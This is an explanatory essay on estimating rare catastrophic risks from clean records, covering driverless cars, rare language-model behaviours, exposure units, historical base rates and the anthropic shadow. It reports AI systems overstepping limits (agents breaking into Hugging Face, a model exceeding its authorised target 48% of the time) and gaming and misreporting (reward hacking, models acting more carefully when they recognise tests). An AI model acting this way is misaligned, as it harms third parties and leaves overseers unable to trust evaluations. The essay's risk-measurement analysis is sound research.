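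Driving 275 million miles without a death is also a hard test to pass. Cars as safe as the average driver would be expected to cause about three deaths over that distance, so they would have a 95% chance of failing. Even cars ten times safer would fail about one time in four. After a single death, the developer would need about 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Americans report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so roughly 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and the same hundred cars could drive that far in about two months. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. They were in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which caused deaths. An analysis that Kalra and Paddock cited found that the cars might have fewer crashes involving only property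 damage, but it was inconclusive about injuries and deaths. By the rule of three, 1.3 million miles without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as about 210 times the human one.

Cars accumulate miles far faster in ordinary use than in tests. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so they cover 275 million miles in about 48 minutes. A fleet of 2,000 driverless taxis, each on the road for 12 hours a day at 25 miles an hour, would cover that distance in about 15 months. But passengers, pedestrians and other drivers would bear the risk while the evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma: early release might help the cars improve sooner and save more lives overall, or the inevitable crash might provoke a backlash that stops the industry.

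Regulators can learn this way because each accident does little harm relative to the number of journeys. They can count deaths, compare them with the rate for human drivers and withdraw a dangerous car. If there were enough AI catastrophes to measure their rate, the harm would already be terrible. Google's early record also shows how hard it is to estimate rare harms from frequent ones, since its promising rate of minor crashes didn't establish how often its cars would cause deaths.

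### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models accumulate exposure faster than any car. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day, while a typical test contains hundreds or thousands. If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 test queries, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers is 0.3%. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean as many as three million harmful answers daily.

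Jones and colleagues get more information out of each query by using its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour of interest. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request almost every time but comply on rare occasions. Two queries that have produced only refusals may therefore differ greatly in this probability. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than drawing millions of answers.

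They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Using the ten highest scores in the test, they fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, and is correct only if the highest scores follow one of the patterns the theory allows.

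Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a 1 in 10⁸ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, to 4.5 and then to about 3.4. The riskiest query in 10,000 would therefore have a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly produce no harmful answers, but testers could still use it to predict that a larger set would include a query that an attacker could repeat until it worked.

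To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make the substance. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base models Anthropic had developed them from. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecasts were that close 86% of the time.

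The method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten. Optimistic errors are the dangerous kind because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000.

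The forecasts are also limited. Jones and colleagues report success across up to three orders of magnitude, but the gap between 1,000 test queries and a billion in use spans six. Their simulated attackers, unlike real ones, do not adapt when a request fails. Even after a model gives a harmful answer, somebody would still have to obtain the materials and use them to cause a catastrophe.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs and suggests that developers use it when deciding whether to release a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, for which simple sampling would take too many trials. It also introduces a way of scoring such estimates, because ordinary measures of error hardly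 distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. At a billion queries a day, that is the difference between a thousand failures a day and one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering. In a simple version, a tester tries many random prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the most extreme behaviour. The tester then makes small changes to those prompts, discards any that fall below the level already reached, and again keeps the most extreme tenth. Multiplying the shares kept in each round gives the probability of the behaviour reached, so six rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a million. Ordinary red teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures, may find the same behaviour but cannot measure how common it is.

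The method needs only a model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten models with published weights and to two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries. They studied extremely long answers and, in the ten open models, endless repetition. These failures waste computing power but are far from catastrophic. They are easy to measure, whereas it is much harder to judge automatically whether an answer is a workable plan for an attack.

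### When a clean test transfers

Eshra and colleagues made the prompts for their experiments by using a second language model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of text. Few users would type anything like them. The estimated probabilities changed substantially with the choice of second model, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. They also describe a more realistic approach that OpenAI has tried, which simulates conversations like those in deployment and counts the bad behaviour. But this approach becomes imprecise when the behaviour is very rare, so neither method yet measures such behaviour under the conditions of real use.

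Jones and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that queries in the test and in use come from the same source. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains how strong this assumption is. It describes a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use the system in a safety-critical product. That is far more hours than the formula requires, but they count only if the new product will give the system the same inputs with the same frequencies, order and timing. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show this in practice.

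They insist that the inputs be identically distributed, not just similar. A special combination of inputs switches some programs into a maintenance mode, in which they stop doing their normal job. The operating record omits this mode because it isn't part of normal use. If the new product occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail repeatedly despite its clean record.

Taken literally, this standard would rule out almost every use of past experience, including the flying hours the FAA relies on. But small differences matter more when the acceptable risk is tiny. Suppose one in 10,000 real inputs is of a kind the tests never included, and nobody knows how the program handles it. No number of passed tests can bring the upper bound on the failure rate below one in 10,000. That might be good enough for a spelling checker, but an aircraft needs a bound several orders of magnitude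 lower.

Engineers may not know which conditions matter. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's cases, the developers of a moderately critical program had tried to make sure it did not depend on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. The conditions a language model operates in are even harder to list, because users invent new requests, connect it to new tools and try to get round its safeguards, and developers replace it with new versions.

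Testing a system can also change how it behaves. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so the cars passed, but the results were a poor guide to pollution on the road. A language model might behave differently under test even if nobody intended it to. Test prompts often describe artificial situations, and a model that could distinguish them from real requests might act more carefully during tests.

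Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Of 300,000 clean tests, only about 3,000 would show how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour would be one in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000. Running more tests would lower the bound slowly, and developers could calculate it only if they knew how often the model recognised tests. If it recognised every test, no number of clean results would put an upper bound on how often it might misbehave in real use. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations or by checking a sample of what the model does after release, though checks after release find failures only once they have happened.

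## Counting exposure when AI systems keep changing

Counting event-free trials of AI requires deciding what one trial is. It could be a year, a model release, a message, or a task that an AI system completes without supervision. The choice greatly changes the resulting numbers. Four event-free years give an upper bound of 53% on the yearly risk. At a billion messages a day, people would send AI models a trillion messages in under three years. If none of those led to a catastrophe, the rule of three would put the risk per message at no more than 3 in a trillion.

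The second figure is no more reassuring than the first. If the risk per message were 3 in a trillion, the next trillion messages would cause three catastrophes on average, and the chance of at least one would be 95%. Dividing a record into smaller trials lowers the bound on the risk per trial but raises the number of trials by the same factor, so the two changes cancel out.

The choice of unit matters when exposure grows. Suppose people send five trillion messages next year, after one trillion in the whole record so far. The upper bound for next year is an average of 15 catastrophes if each message carries the same small danger, but 0.75 if the danger depends only on time. The right unit therefore depends on what causes the danger. Messages are a sensible unit for the danger that a model gives someone the missing step in making a weapon. Releases are a better unit for faults that enter a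 model during training, because such a fault arrives once per release, however many people use the model. Unsupervised tasks are a better unit for the danger that an AI system works against its users, because it would probably need a long task and access to tools to do so.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a survey of base rates for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), compares several units of exposure using one set of incidents. These are reported "critical" incidents since 1982, a category that includes events that nearly killed many people or nearly caused serious disruption to a whole country. About 0.03% of all AI companies had been involved in one, compared with 11% of the major companies. If history ran again with the same number of companies, each independent of the others, the chance of at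 least one critical incident would be 99% counting all companies and 65% counting only the major ones. With patents or journal articles as the unit, it would be practically 100%.

### Copies with the same faults

A trillion messages would count as a trillion trials only if they were independent, and messages handled by copies of one model are not. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, runs each of its test tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only 1 task in 64 would have produced six successes.

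Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, ρ, between two attempts at the same task. For estimating the model's average success rate, n attempts at one task are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at different tasks. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, ρ is 2/3. Six attempts are then worth about 1.4, and no number of attempts at one task is ever worth more than 1.5.

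Suppose developers have released ten models, and people have sent each of them 100 billion messages without a catastrophe. That is strong evidence that the risk per message from those models is low, as long as people keep using them in the same way. But the next model could have a dangerous fault that the others lacked, and the sample for estimating that risk is only ten models. With no such fault in ten models, the 95% upper bound on the share of models that have one is 26%. The effective sample may be even smaller than ten, because developers train successive models by similar methods on similar data.

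Short trials also provide little evidence about long ones. METR does not treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. It reserves the term for work that nobody can divide this way, such as debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes another problem.

### A hazard that doubles every year

The bound of 53% also assumed a constant hazard. Suppose instead that the hazard was 1.25% in the first year after ChatGPT's release and has doubled every year since. The table compares this with a constant hazard of 10%.

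| Year since ChatGPT's release | Doubling hazard | Chance of no catastrophe so far | The same chance at a constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 99% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 96% | 81% |
| 3 | 5% | 91% | 73% |
| 4 | 10% | 82% | 66% |
| 5 | 20% | 66% | 59% |
| 6 | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| 7 | 80% | 8% | 48% |

Under the doubling hazard, the chance of four event-free years is 0.9875 × 0.975 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 82%. Someone who believed in that hazard in 2022 would have expected four years without a catastrophe, and would now expect a 20% chance of one in the fifth year. Four event-free years are less likely at a constant 10%, so they are evidence for the doubling hazard over the constant one by about 1.25 to 1, even though the doubling hazard gives twice the risk in the coming year.

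Doubling has this effect because each new year adds slightly more hazard than all the earlier years together. In units of the first year's hazard, the first four years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, and the fifth adds 16. If the record shows only that the expected number of catastrophes over the past four years was at most three, the upper bound for the fifth year is 3.2, which corresponds to a 96% chance of at least one. A longer record would not help, because the bound for the next year would still be about three after twenty years of doubling.

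The doubling cannot continue past the seventh year, when the hazard reaches 80%, so anyone who expects it also has to say where the hazard levels off. The hypothesis is easy to test, but only by living through the years in which its supporters expect the catastrophe. Three more quiet years would reduce its likelihood to 8%, and its supporters ought to have given it up by the end of 2029.

### Danger that begins at a threshold

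If the hazard keeps doubling, the early years still carry some risk, so they provide some evidence. But if the danger begins only above a certain level of capability, such as the ability to carry out months of scientific research without help, and no system has reached that level, the years so far provide no evidence. As in the earlier example, an optimist and a pessimist would both have expected each year to pass without a catastrophe, so the likelihood ratio would stay at 1 even after forty such years.

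In practice nobody knows where such a threshold would lie, but years without a catastrophe can make the lower possibilities less likely. Someone can have good reason to become more optimistic about AI in general and, because capabilities keep rising, more worried about the next year. Suppose a person gives even odds to two views: that AI is always safe, and that it becomes dangerous at one of ten capability levels, each equally likely. AI reaches one new level at the start of each year, and once it is dangerous, the chance of a catastrophe is 50% a year. In the first year, the person should put the chance of a catastrophe at 2.5%. After four years without one, the probability that AI is always safe rises from 50% to 59%. But AI is about to reach a fifth level, and the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is 5.7%, more than twice what it was in the first year.

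### How long the newest systems have been in use

How much of this applies to real systems depends on how fast they are changing. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system can work alone. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

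The title of METR's 20 November update describes the problem: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for the length of these tasks, which is a tenfold increase every year. Nobody knows whether the hazard grows in proportion, but if it did, the coming year would contain nine times as much of it as all previous years combined.

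The newest models have hardly any record of their own. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. By 4 December it had been in use for three months without a catastrophe, which gives an upper bound of about 12 catastrophes a year. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its 17 days without a catastrophe give an upper bound of 64 a year, or more than one a week. No one thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, but the evidence that it is lower has to come from tests or from the record of older models.

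Older models are an imperfect guide to newer ones because a single release can be a large step. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 162 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that a five-point gain on this index has corresponded to a doubling of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. By that estimate, Astra succeeds at this rate on tasks about 1.7 times as long as Sol does.

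The steps may also be coming faster. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

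If models improve twice as fast, developers have half as much time to find out what goes wrong at each level of capability before they move to the next.

Some people who study AI risk read these results as a sign of immediate danger. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Paul Christiano thinks there is a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months will kill very large numbers of people or bring down the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls the prediction that the government could be overthrown so soon an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

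Other measurements show much less autonomy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. An estimate based on benchmark scores is 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, even though Naam adjusted that figure in AI's favour to account for unclear instructions and broken tools. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which publishes the capabilities index, tried six models on its own work and none met its standard for an employee. METR asked models to design new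 tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

If Naam is right, any hazard that depends on autonomy is probably rising more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. But that would also mean AI systems have completed very few long tasks on their own outside tests, so the record so far, without a catastrophe, includes even less experience with the kind of AI that most worries people. Much of that experience is recent. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. If use had always grown at that rate, October would account for 38% of all use up to the end of that month.

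### Harm that has not yet come to light

A period with no visible catastrophe may also include one that has already begun. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people breathe it in, so the lack of cancer cases in its early years of use did not show that it was safe. AI could also do delayed harm, for example if it wrote a flaw into widely used software and attackers found it years later.

A delay before harm surfaces matters more when the hazard is rising. If the delay is two years, four quiet years provide evidence only about the first two, which accounted for a fifth of the total hazard in the doubling example. The chance of a clean record so far rises from 82% to 96%, so the record is even weaker evidence.

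This argument has limits, because large, sudden losses are hard to overlook. Anyone who claims that catastrophes are already under way needs to explain what would keep them hidden and give evidence for it. Otherwise the claim would fit any record. Some slow harms would never count as catastrophes, because the working definition requires a single incident.

It may be getting harder to see what AI systems are doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. The more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the less there is to read. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what that model can do without written reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, although the test was nearly too easy to give a firm answer. The model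 reached this level years earlier than the same researchers had forecast. Using data up to April 2026, they had expected models to reach seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### What four quiet years do count against

The record is still evidence against a steady hazard of 50% a year. It is also strong evidence against predictions that disaster would come soon after the public gained access to chatbots, or soon after models could write working computer code, because both happened years ago. If one message in a billion led to a catastrophe, there would now be about one catastrophe a day. Any remaining danger must be much rarer than that, or must depend on conditions that ordinary conversations lack.

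The hazard could also plausibly stay low as capability grows, because companies release models in steps, see what goes wrong and correct it before the next release. If growing capability would double the hazard each year but developers' corrections halve it again, it would stay at 1.25%, and the chance of four quiet years would be 95%. Without any correction the chance is 82%, so four quiet years are only about 1.16 times as likely if correction works. Checking whether particular faults disappear would give better evidence.

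After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when run without the safeguards it has in public use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test and reported the result itself, and even a hundred trials without a failure would leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. The working time OpenAI recorded for safety and alignment research also grew by 77% between January and September.

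Correcting a model's behaviour is of limited use if the correction doesn't last in later releases. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often strays from what the user asked for, and warns of reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task). He had thought "those days were behind us". This is one commentator's impression, and the behaviour differs from attacking an unauthorised target, but it is a reason to test each new release.

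Correction also has to offset any growth in the hazard. To keep the hazard level, developers must remove half of it each year if it would otherwise double, or 90% if it would otherwise grow tenfold. They can correct only what they see go wrong, so they would get no warning from an AI system whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

### Borrowing the records of other technologies

If AI's own record is too short to estimate the risk, the longer record of other catastrophes might serve instead. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as frequent, so he puts the rate of events that kill 10% of the population at 0.2% a year, which gives a 5% chance of such an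 event over 25 years.

People have invented many technologies in that time, and none directly caused a disaster on this scale. Steinhardt accepts that this should lower the estimate for AI. But the record depends on how large a disaster must be to count. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, more than a million times the working definition's threshold of 50. By the lower standard, airliners, dams and chemical plants have all caused catastrophes, and a new technology that caused none would be the exception.

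Steinhardt then asks what the killers in his list have in common. Diseases and invasive species copy themselves and meet victims that have not adapted to them, and armies coordinate to seize land or power. AI can copy itself, and developers could train it to coordinate, so he adds 10 percentage points to the 5% base rate for the next 25 years. Two thirds of the resulting 15% estimate therefore comes from his judgement of what AI resembles, and the rest from five centuries of data.

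Steinhardt also questions whether years are the right unit. The world economy doubled as many times after 1900 as it had in the previous nineteen centuries, so if disasters kept pace with economic growth, they should now be far more common. He doubts that the data support this. Among events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, he finds nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. This gives optimists some support, since these disasters became rarer while technology advanced rapidly. He thinks the improvement in food production may last but the decline in war may not.

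Freitas-Groff looks specifically at extinction. His estimates for the risk over 50 years vary enormously with the reference class:

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| AI systems to date | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
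| Arrival of a more intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |

Freitas-Groff's estimates from past inventions use the Jeffreys prior. After n threatening inventions and no extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(2 + 2n). The hard part is choosing n. Counting inventions individually gives 0.6%, which implies an n of about 81. Grouping similar inventions together leaves about nine and gives 5%. A third method gives 6.3%, which implies about seven. He suggests treating such figures as upper limits, because the prior starts at a 50% chance of extinction.

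The species estimates have the same problem. About half of large animal species died out soon after humans reached them. But if the arrival of any great ape counts as a trial, the average falls to 6.25%, because seven of the eight living great ape species caused no such extinctions. If the arrival of any primate counts, it falls to 0.1%. Freitas-Groff gives the species class the most weight, and someone who thinks only humans are a fair comparison for advanced AI will be far more worried than someone who includes all primates.

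He considers AI's own record uninformative about extinction. When he wrote, at most a few dozen fatal incidents had involved AI, and none of the curves he fitted to the death tolls passed a statistical test. Even if one had, more powerful systems would probably be more dangerous than these figures suggest. The longer record of inventions contains no extinctions, but it has a different weakness, since nobody would have survived to record one.

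## Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) illustrates survivorship bias with a researcher, David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. He finds ten 100-year-olds who eat that way and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because anyone who had died of a heart attack could not have been in his group. The mistake would be to treat people who reached 100 as typical of everyone on the diet, and David could avoid it by finding out what happened to the rest.

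Humanity cannot find its own extinction in the historical record, because nobody would be left to look. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom use the title phrase for past events that observers cannot find in their own history because those events would have prevented them from existing. They argue that anyone who estimates the risk of such events from Earth's past will underestimate it. If they are right, humanity's long survival is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

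### The chance of disaster and the chance of survival

Their model has one kind of catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption. P is the chance that it happens in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. In their example, the period is a million years, P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1.

Imagine 200 planets like Earth. Over a million years, 100 of them have an eruption, and people survive on only ten of those. People also survive on all 100 planets without an eruption. Of the 110 planets that still have people, ten have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the risk from these records would get 10 in 110, or 1/11, but the true risk was 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high.

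In general, the chance that survivors have a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The top line is the chance that the catastrophe happens and people survive it, and the bottom line is the total chance of survival. Dividing P by this fraction gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

With P fixed at 0.5, it grows quickly as the catastrophe becomes deadlier.

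| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Survivors who find one in their past | Overconfidence (η) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | 50.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 500.5 |

As Q approaches 0, η grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to wipe out humanity, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

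The argument applies only to hazards that people estimate mainly from Earth's record. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, no one would be here to find the crater, but astronomers can search the sky for objects of that size. They can also estimate the danger from a passing star or black hole by studying the Sun's neighbourhood. Selection can also add disasters to the record. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) claims that if the impact 65 million years ago had been smaller, humans would not exist either. If so, every human history must include an impact of about that size, however rare such impacts are.

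In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether a particle accelerator could destroy the world, for example by setting off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They argued that it could not, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure anyone, because nobody could survive vacuum decay, so any observer would find that it had not happened yet.

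### Bounds meant to escape the shadow

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already raised this problem. They argued that humanity's existence does not rule out vacuum decay sterilising a typical region of space every 10,000 years, since Earth might have been lucky. They therefore used the date when Earth formed as evidence, because luck could not explain it as easily.

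Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If regions of space rarely lasted that long, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region survives until t, where τ is the average time between catastrophes. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that wait lowers every planet's chance of surviving until it has observers by the same factor.

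If catastrophes sterilised a planet more often than once every 2.5 billion years on average, an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed as late as Earth. The chance falls below 1% if the average interval is under 1.6 billion years, and below 0.1% if it is under 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate of sterilising catastrophes at no more than about one per billion years. The relevant collisions occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as they do in accelerators, so the yearly risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. The bound does not cover disasters that require new technology, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague.

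Tegmark and Bostrom considered only events that would permanently sterilise a planet. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, considered all natural threats to the human species together, including unknown ones. They assumed a constant extinction rate and noted that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Surviving that long would be about a tenth as likely at a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year as at a rate close to zero, and about a millionth as likely at 1 in 14,000. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 67,000. If the count starts two million years ago, with the first members of the genus *Homo*, the rate that makes survival a tenth as likely falls from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000.

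To allow for the shadow, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues supposed that humans had to pass some further step, such as the invention of language or science, before anyone could study the record. They compared extinction rates using only histories in which humans pass that step. If the step happens by chance, with the same probability each year, the bound of 1 in 14,000 rises by a factor of only about 1.2, even when the step is extremely improbable.

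The correction is small because a high extinction rate leaves a species little time to develop science. If human species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually fast, and their scientists would look back on about 1,000 years of history rather than 200,000.

The correction becomes large only if science could not have developed early. If it always took almost exactly 200,000 years, every scientist would find at least that much history, whatever the extinction rate, and on this analysis that history would be no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, fewer than one species in 200 million would survive that long, and they doubt that anyone can be so sure that science could not have come early. They also note that some people in Africa were making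 art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' best check uses records of other species' extinctions, which people can study because their own species survived. The highest estimate they cite for a typical mammal species is 1.8 extinctions per million years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, far below the bound of 1 in 14,000 a year. Mass extinctions have come about once every 30 million years.

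### Volcanoes, Martians and a barking dog

Thomas argues that none of these corrections was needed. In a case he calls Supervolcano, Earth has one inhabitant in each generation. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who lives many generations in, knows Q but not P. He studies the rocks and finds that eruptions came before a fraction f of the generations so far. Ćirković and colleagues appear to think that f will be far below P. Thomas thinks Jack should conclude that P is close to f, and he uses two simpler cases to argue for this.

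In Barking Dog, Jacob flips a coin repeatedly to estimate how often it lands heads. His dog Gemma barks with a known probability each time she sees heads, but she stays silent throughout. Jacob has counted the heads himself, so he doesn't need to infer from her silence that there were few. If there were eight, and Gemma ignores each one with probability 0.1, the chance of silence was 0.1⁸ whether the coin was fair or biased. Her silence therefore gives him no further evidence about the coin, and he should base his estimate on the fraction of flips that landed heads.

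In The Martians, eruptions take the place of heads and extinction takes the place of barking. Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where life is in no danger. She could have found a dead planet, but she finds that eruptions came before a fraction f of Earth's generations and that life survived them all. She can reason as Jacob did.

Now suppose Jack and Jill tell each other everything they know. They then agree about every eruption and about who is alive on each planet. They differ only in who they are, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of P. A person's conclusions should depend on the evidence he has, and Jack has the same evidence about eruptions as Jill, even though he could never have discovered a fatal one.

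This leaves the factor of 5.5 to explain. If somebody told Jack that P was 1/2, he should expect to find eruptions before only 1/11 of the generations, since he knows that none of them was fatal. But if he does not know P and finds eruptions before 1/11 of the generations, he should not conclude that P is 1/2, because he would have been unlikely to be alive if P were so high.

Suppose Jack finds two eruptions in 22 generations, and Q is 0.1. The table gives the probability of his evidence if P is 1/2 and if P is 1/11.

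| Evidence | Value of P it supports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 22 generations | 1/11 | about 79,000 to 1 |
| Two eruptions, given that none was fatal | 1/2 | about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | about 5,150 to 1 |

The second row shows the real effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe, but Jack's survival is much stronger evidence in the opposite direction. The combined ratio is exactly what he would get from a coin that landed heads twice in 22 flips, so his survival cancels the supposed underestimate.

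The same cancellation is visible in a more general formula that Ćirković and colleagues give. If there are N occasions for a disaster, each disaster has probability α, and each is lethal with probability β, the chance of seeing k disasters and surviving is

(N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

Only the last factor depends on how lethal the disasters are, and it does not contain α. Someone whose prior treats α and β as independent should therefore estimate α from the count of disasters alone, as Jacob does with his coin.

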